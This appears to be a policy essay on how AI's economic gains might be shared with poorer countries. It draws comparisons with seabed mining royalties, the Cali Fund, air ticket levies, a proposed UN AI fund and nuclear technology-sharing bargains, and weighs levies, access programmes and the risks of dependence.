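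Some AI companies already fall under the Cali Fund. Its list of relevant industries includes AI services related to genetic data, so a company that trained a model on public gene sequences to design new proteins would be expected to pay. It is less clear whether the developer of a general chatbot trained on a lot of biology text would be too, and in the draft, the president asks governments what they think counts as "indirect use".

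The Windfall Clause lets companies promise money while payment still seems remote. The Cali Fund, by contrast, asks for money now from companies that already use the data for free. A voluntary AI levy introduced today would be in much the same position as the Cali Fund.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with advanced technology would claim them, and proposed that they belong to everyone. Three years later the General Assembly declared the seabed outside national waters "the common heritage of mankind", by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions.

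The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into detailed rules. No country or company can own the international seabed. A company must obtain a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which represents all members of the convention and is supposed to share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard for developing countries.

The 1982 rules placed heavy demands on mining companies. An applicant had to propose two sites of similar value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Companies had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy the technology elsewhere. The rules also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. A company had to pay either 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that, or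 a lower percentage plus a share of its profits.

The United States voted against the convention, Britain and West Germany abstained, and none of the three signed it. They objected most strongly to the rules on technology and production. By the early 1990s metal prices were low, nobody was close to mining, and developing countries wanted the industrial powers to join before the convention took effect.

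A 1994 agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the fixed payment rates. The Enterprise kept its right to reserved sites but lost its guaranteed funding from governments. Future payments had to fall within the range that mining companies pay on land. Britain and Germany then joined the convention. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Developing countries gave up most of the terms that the United States disliked without getting American membership in return.

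The Authority's members have still not agreed on the royalty. They missed targets in 2023 and 2025 for finishing the commercial mining rules, which include payment terms. Exploration companies pay fees, but these mainly cover the Authority's costs.

Even a settled royalty might bring in little for each country. If a mine sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 6% royalty, near the upper end of what negotiators have discussed for the early years, it would pay $120 million a year. That is about $700,000 for each of the Authority's roughly 170 members, or about a cent and a half for each person on Earth. Under the 1982 rules, the same mine would have paid $240 million a year in its later years.

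In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for American companies to mine the international seabed under a US law from 1980, without the permission of the International Seabed Authority. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. The Authority's head and several governments, including China's, objected that no country may license mining there on its own. The United States replies that it never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and that mining the seabed is a freedom of the high seas.

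A company mining under an American licence would pay no royalty to the Authority. The 1980 law originally imposed a tax of 0.75% of the metal's value, which the United States was to set aside for sharing under a future treaty. The tax on the mine in the example would have been $15 million a year, but it expired in 1990, before any mining had begun. Trump's order did ask officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible.

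### Whether AI is a common heritage

Developers trained their models on books, websites, code and conversations from all over the world. Nobody planned this collection, and most contributors received nothing. This was the most popular reason for sharing AI's benefits in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogue. It resembles Pardo's argument about the seabed, in that a few companies have the technology to profit from something that everyone has a claim to.

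Metal on the ocean floor is worth little until somebody builds a ship to collect it. The comparison therefore holds despite the common objection that the text was worth little until companies spent billions of dollars on chips and engineers. The seabed rules account for the mining company's spending by letting it keep most of the income and requiring it to pay a share.

The seabed comparison is weaker on ownership, because nobody owned the seabed, whereas much of the text used to train AI has an author or publisher with a legal claim to it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The payments covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so most authors in poorer countries could not benefit. The judge had also ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use under American law, so people who wrote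 public web pages have even less to claim in an American court.

Copying text also does not use it up, whereas a company that collects a field of metal-bearing rocks leaves none for anyone else. After a developer has trained a model on Wikipedia, a university in Nairobi can train another on the same articles. The university is shorter of computing power than of text, so a claim to a share of chips or of market access might help it more than a claim to the data. Writers and translators can still lose income if the model replaces their work, but that is a reason to compensate them, not to treat the text as common property.

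Deciding who should receive the money would be difficult too. If each country received a share in proportion to the training text its people wrote, most of the money would go to rich countries. Almost half of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for training, are in English. Makowska-Curran similarly found that a formula giving priority to where genetic data originated would send nearly half of the Cali Fund to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states. An argument based on shared knowledge helps poorer countries only if the knowledge belongs to all of humanity, with an equal share for each person or a larger one for people in need.

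The seabed differs from AI most clearly in timing. Governments declared the seabed a common heritage in 1970, when no company had mined it commercially and no shareholders stood to lose from the decision. Nobody knew which countries' companies would succeed, although the industrial countries had a head start. AI developers already own their models, and investors have bought shares expecting the profits to be theirs. Declaring AI a common heritage now would take something from identifiable people, who have money and the support of a powerful government.

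None of this rules out a levy, since governments regularly tax things that people already own, but the levy would have to rest on ordinary taxing powers. The common-heritage argument could help persuade voters that such a tax was fair, though it would not give a poorer country legal title to any part of OpenAI. The seabed has not yet provided any royalties to share, even with legal title, early agreement and a treaty that nearly every country joined.

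### A ticket levy for AI

A small group of countries could copy the French design more closely by adding a fixed charge to AI subscriptions. If France and Spain had 20 million paying subscribers between them and charged each one €1 a month, or €12 a year, they would collect €240 million a year. That is more than the French ticket levy raised in any of its early years. The charge would apply equally to customers of French developers and of OpenAI, with no revenue threshold, so it would be harder to call discriminatory than a digital services tax.

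A subscription charge would also do little to share AI rents. Customers would pay most of it, just as passengers pay the ticket levy. People who used free chatbots would pay nothing, and the charge would barely affect chip companies. A levy on a percentage of developers' revenue would come closer to taxing rent, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to ask the US government for help. A 1% levy on the example company's $25 billion of EU sales would raise $250 million, about as much as the subscription charge would raise in France and Spain.

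Poorer countries could also join. Mali and Niger introduced the air ticket levy even though they were among the countries Unitaid was meant to help. With an AI levy, poorer countries might reasonably prefer to keep what they collected and ask only richer members to pay into the common fund. The fund would lose little revenue, because most paying subscribers are in richer countries.

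## Sharing access to AI and computing power instead of money

Taxes, levies and pledges require somebody to give up money. A government or company could instead provide poorer countries with AI services, chips or training. Providing these can cost less than giving cash, open new markets and win allies, so it may require less generosity. This approach also leaves most of the rent with the companies that already earn it.

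### Why access is easier to give than cash

Suppose the example company wants to provide lower-income countries with $600 million a year. A cash transfer would cost it the full $600 million, while free AI use with a list price of $600 million would cost it $180 million if it spends 30 cents on computing for each dollar it normally charges. The company would lose few sales, because most recipients could not have paid full price. But recipients would probably value the free use at less than $600 million, since they couldn't spend it on clinics or roads.

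This calculation assumes that the company has spare computing power. A developer that is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, would have to turn away paying customers or rent more chips to provide free use, which could then cost it nearly as much as giving cash.

Companies can also gain by charging less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country, and Clare and colleagues noted that no leading developer varied its prices by region. That August OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. If hardly anyone will pay $20 a month, a $5 plan can increase profit, so offering one doesn't depend on generosity or a government's consent.

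Governments have strategic reasons to share access to AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a debate in Washington between people who wanted to keep powerful AI among a few close allies and others who wanted to export it widely. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, argues that competition with China will depend largely on which country innovates and spreads its technology fastest. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined an American-led framework, Pax Silica, within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats this as a diplomatic breakthrough. Both countries are rich, however, so their joining is weak evidence of what access can achieve in poorer ones.

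Clare and colleagues distinguish such geopolitical motives from two others: helping poorer countries grow, and letting them develop and control their own technology. These aims can conflict. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, advises Washington to support useful AI applications abroad partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own computing power. A programme that followed this advice could help a country's economy while discouraging it from building its own AI industry.

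### The proposed UN fund

The largest proposed gift is a Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would give the least equipped countries a minimum of computing power, data and trained staff within two to four years. These countries could then adapt existing models, though not train leading ones.

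At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. For the example company, with revenue of $100 billion, the target would be 3%. The summit's declaration also referred to a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources, but set no budget for it.

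Contributions to the fund would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. On the example company's entire revenue, this would be $10 million to $50 million a year. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. Guterres's report cites the air ticket levy as a model, but passengers have to pay that levy. A voluntary donation is closer to the Cali Fund, which has raised almost nothing.

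Another suggestion is to sell bonds backed by long-term donor pledges, which could protect the money from annual budget votes. For vaccines, donor governments have made legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank manages the bond sales, so Gavi, the vaccine alliance, receives the money immediately. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. Similar bonds could pay for AI training, but they are less suitable for chips, because donors would still be paying for the hardware long after it was obsolete.

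In July 2026, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November (allAfrica, 2026), and he leaves office at the end of December. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated training and research centres for a related UN network.

The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund, which supports work such as AI governance talks and safeguards for digital public services, gives some idea of donors' enthusiasm. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), puts total commitments since 2023 at $8.6 million. The donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, but not the United States or China. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Canada alone has raised its fund to help companies pay for computing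 power to C$1 billion, about 80 times the UN fund's total.

Poorer countries want more than access to finished AI products. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought 163 national delegations to Geneva in July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the chairs stressed in their summary the ability to develop and govern AI as well as use it. Poorer countries can make that case at the Dialogue, but it has no budget for chips or training.

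### National and company programmes

Most of the larger programmes are closer to sales than gifts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies can offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The subsidy is only the amount the buyer saves on financing. A government that borrows $100 million at 5% instead of 9% saves $4 million in the first year, while the suppliers receive the whole $100 million.

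American support of this kind was small at first. Clare and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to finance foreign purchases of American AI. In 2024 the Biden administration announced a separate partnership with $100 million for training and access in developing countries.

Companies' partnerships with countries often combine investment, sales and free training. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital initiative in Kenya, including a laboratory for local entrepreneurs. OpenAI's country programme, which began in 2025, offers governments help with data centres and local versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI also expected its partners to invest in Stargate, its data centre project, so some of the money could go to the United States.

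China has combined diplomacy with free models. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Signing may have required little of those governments, so the number is weak evidence of how much help they will receive. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many models. The models are free, but users still need chips and electricity to run them.

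| Programme | Amount | What the recipient pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion target | Nothing | Training and computing projects in the least equipped countries |
| Horizon1000 (OpenAI and the Gates Foundation) | $50 million | Nothing | Projects for clinics in African countries |
| Chinese open models | No fixed budget | Nothing for the model, full price for computing | Chip, cloud and electricity companies |
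| US export finance | Nearly $8 million, 2020 to 2023 | The purchase price, on easier credit | American suppliers |
| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | $1 billion announced | Normally the market price for services | Construction, training and other projects in Kenya |

Large totals can also combine these categories. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). Development banks usually count loans and private investment in the money they hope to "mobilise", and recipients have to repay the loans.

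### Benefits in return for safety commitments

A leading state might share more if it received something in return. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies. O'Keefe was also the lead author of the Windfall Clause. Members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes.
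2. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
3. All members would use export controls and other measures to stop outsiders from undermining the agreement.

A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. Poorer members could choose among subsidised use of AI, help adapting models, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these members to help write the terms from the beginning, because some countries feel that similar promises about nuclear technology fell short.

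The agreement has to keep working after a member leaves. A country that received chips or model weights could leave and keep them, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. Cloud access avoids this because the provider can switch it off, but that also gives the recipient a reason to fear depending on the provider.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies more on exclusion, proposing that states without certified regulation of advanced AI be barred from importing advanced chips. Clare and colleagues warn of a coercive version, in which leading states restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions as a benefit. Recipients would accept new obligations to regain access to something they could previously have bought.

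A safety promise is worth most when it comes from a country that could otherwise build dangerous models. Ghana has no developer near the frontier, so the United States would gain little from Ghana's promise not to build them. The United Arab Emirates has energy, capital and AI developers of its own, so its cooperation is worth much more. A bargain based on safety would therefore tend to favor countries with bargaining power over countries in need. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use its importance as a market to demand better terms, perhaps for other countries too.

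Buyers can also set safety conditions. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said her government should buy a foreign AI model only if it can cut the model off in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that agreeing to safety principles should be a condition of market access. The EU could probably enforce such a rule, but a company might leave Barbados rather than comply.

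### What the nuclear bargain delivered

*Chips for Peace* takes its name from Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in 1953. He offered to share civilian nuclear technology and proposed an international agency that would hold uranium from the nuclear powers' stockpiles and use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the large uranium bank he described. The United States instead gave many countries research reactors, fuel and training directly. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries.

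Early recipients gave weak promises in return. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections. In 1974 it used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, set stricter terms. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, members promised to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers that joined promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

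The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has brought poorer countries modest material benefits. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund relies on voluntary contributions, and its recent target has been roughly €100 million a year, or less than €700,000 per country if divided equally among about 150 countries. The programme has helped with cancer treatment and pest control, but few poorer countries have nuclear power. Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa, while India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, each have more power reactors than all of Africa. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals since the Cold War, but none of those in the treaty has disarmed.

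The record on restraint in building nuclear weapons is better. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Technical help probably explains only a small part of this restraint, since many governments relied on an ally's protection or feared starting an arms race with their neighbours. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. But Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions.

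Two cases come closer to a direct trade of benefits for restraint. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the two countries' security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the reactors were never finished.

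These cases suggest that benefits can persuade countries to show restraint, at least temporarily, when the benefits are valuable and the supplier can credibly withhold them. South Korea also depended on American military protection, which an AI agreement might not offer. A few thousand free subscriptions would give a government much less reason to accept limits. Verification would also be harder because, as O'Keefe acknowledges, methods for checking how a country has used its AI chips are still unproven.

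### Dependence and export controls

The most serious objection to sharing access is that the provider can withdraw it. Suppose Ghana's tax office replaces half its staff with a free American AI system, and three years later the provider starts charging or the American government orders it to end the service. Ghana might then be worse off than if it had refused the offer. Clare and colleagues also warn that a leading state could threaten to cut off access to extract concessions on unrelated issues. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft power, and point out that earlier benefit-sharing in health and space rarely reduced imbalances of power.

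A recipient can reduce the danger by using several suppliers, keeping its data portable, and maintaining an open model as a backup. These precautions cost money and require trained staff. Clare and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and specialised applications for fields such as health and farming, which carry fewer security risks. Internet cables would also remain useful if the AI provider left. Canada's new computing fund reflects a similar concern about dependence, since it pays more when companies use computing power that Canadians own and operate.

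The United States uses export controls to limit what it shares. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies would have faced almost no restrictions and countries such as China and Russia a ban, with a large group of countries in between. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The rule would have affected the United Arab Emirates more than Malawi, because orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips were exempt from the licence requirement. Most of the poorest countries are limited more by a lack of money, electricity and trained staff than by American export controls.

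*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on dangerous capabilities to try to reconcile the two aims. In practice, a government could offer access to AI applications widely and reserve large chip exports for countries it trusts. That would be politically easier, but most recipients would remain customers.

Access could also increase the home country's revenue. If a programme eventually doubled the example company's sales to lower-income countries to $20 billion, at the same 40% margin, the company's profit would rise by $4 billion. The United States taxes company profits at 21%, so it could collect up to $840 million more. The UN protocol would allow recipient countries to tax the extra payments too, which would give the American government a reason to make its help conditional on their not doing so.

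### When access raises incomes

A country can gain from AI even if all the rent goes abroad. Suppose a software company in Accra pays the example company $20,000 a year for AI that lets its staff do extra work, for which clients pay $100,000. If there are no other costs, the Ghanaian company and its workers gain $80,000. At a 40% margin, the AI company earns a profit of $8,000, a tenth of Ghana's gain.

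The gain may shrink if software companies in India and Poland use the same AI. Competition could reduce the price of the extra work to $40,000, leaving a gain of $20,000 in Ghana. The other $60,000 would go to clients, many of them in richer countries. If the AI made crop advice or medical tests cheaper for people in Ghana, competition would pass the savings to them. Access therefore raises local incomes most reliably when the customers are also local.

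Cheap access to AI does not make up for exports that AI replaces. If a British bank ends a $1 million contract with a call centre in Accra and spends $200,000 on AI instead, Ghana loses $1 million of export income, no matter how little its residents pay for AI. Ghana recovers only if the workers find other productive jobs, perhaps with AI's help.

People also need electricity, a phone or other device, and an internet connection to use AI. Clare and colleagues report that 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and cite a study in the region in which 47% of urban residents had internet access but only 12% of rural residents did. A free AI farming assistant would do little for a farmer without a phone or a connection, so funding electricity and mobile networks might raise rural incomes more than funding AI subscriptions would.

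Finally, the gain depends on how much the AI developer can charge later. Once the software company in Accra relies on the service, the developer could raise the price from $20,000 to $90,000, and the software company would still be slightly better off paying. The developer would then capture nearly all the benefit as rent. If the software company could run an equally good open model for $30,000, the developer could not charge much more than that. Chinese open models can therefore protect incomes in Ghana even at companies that never use them.
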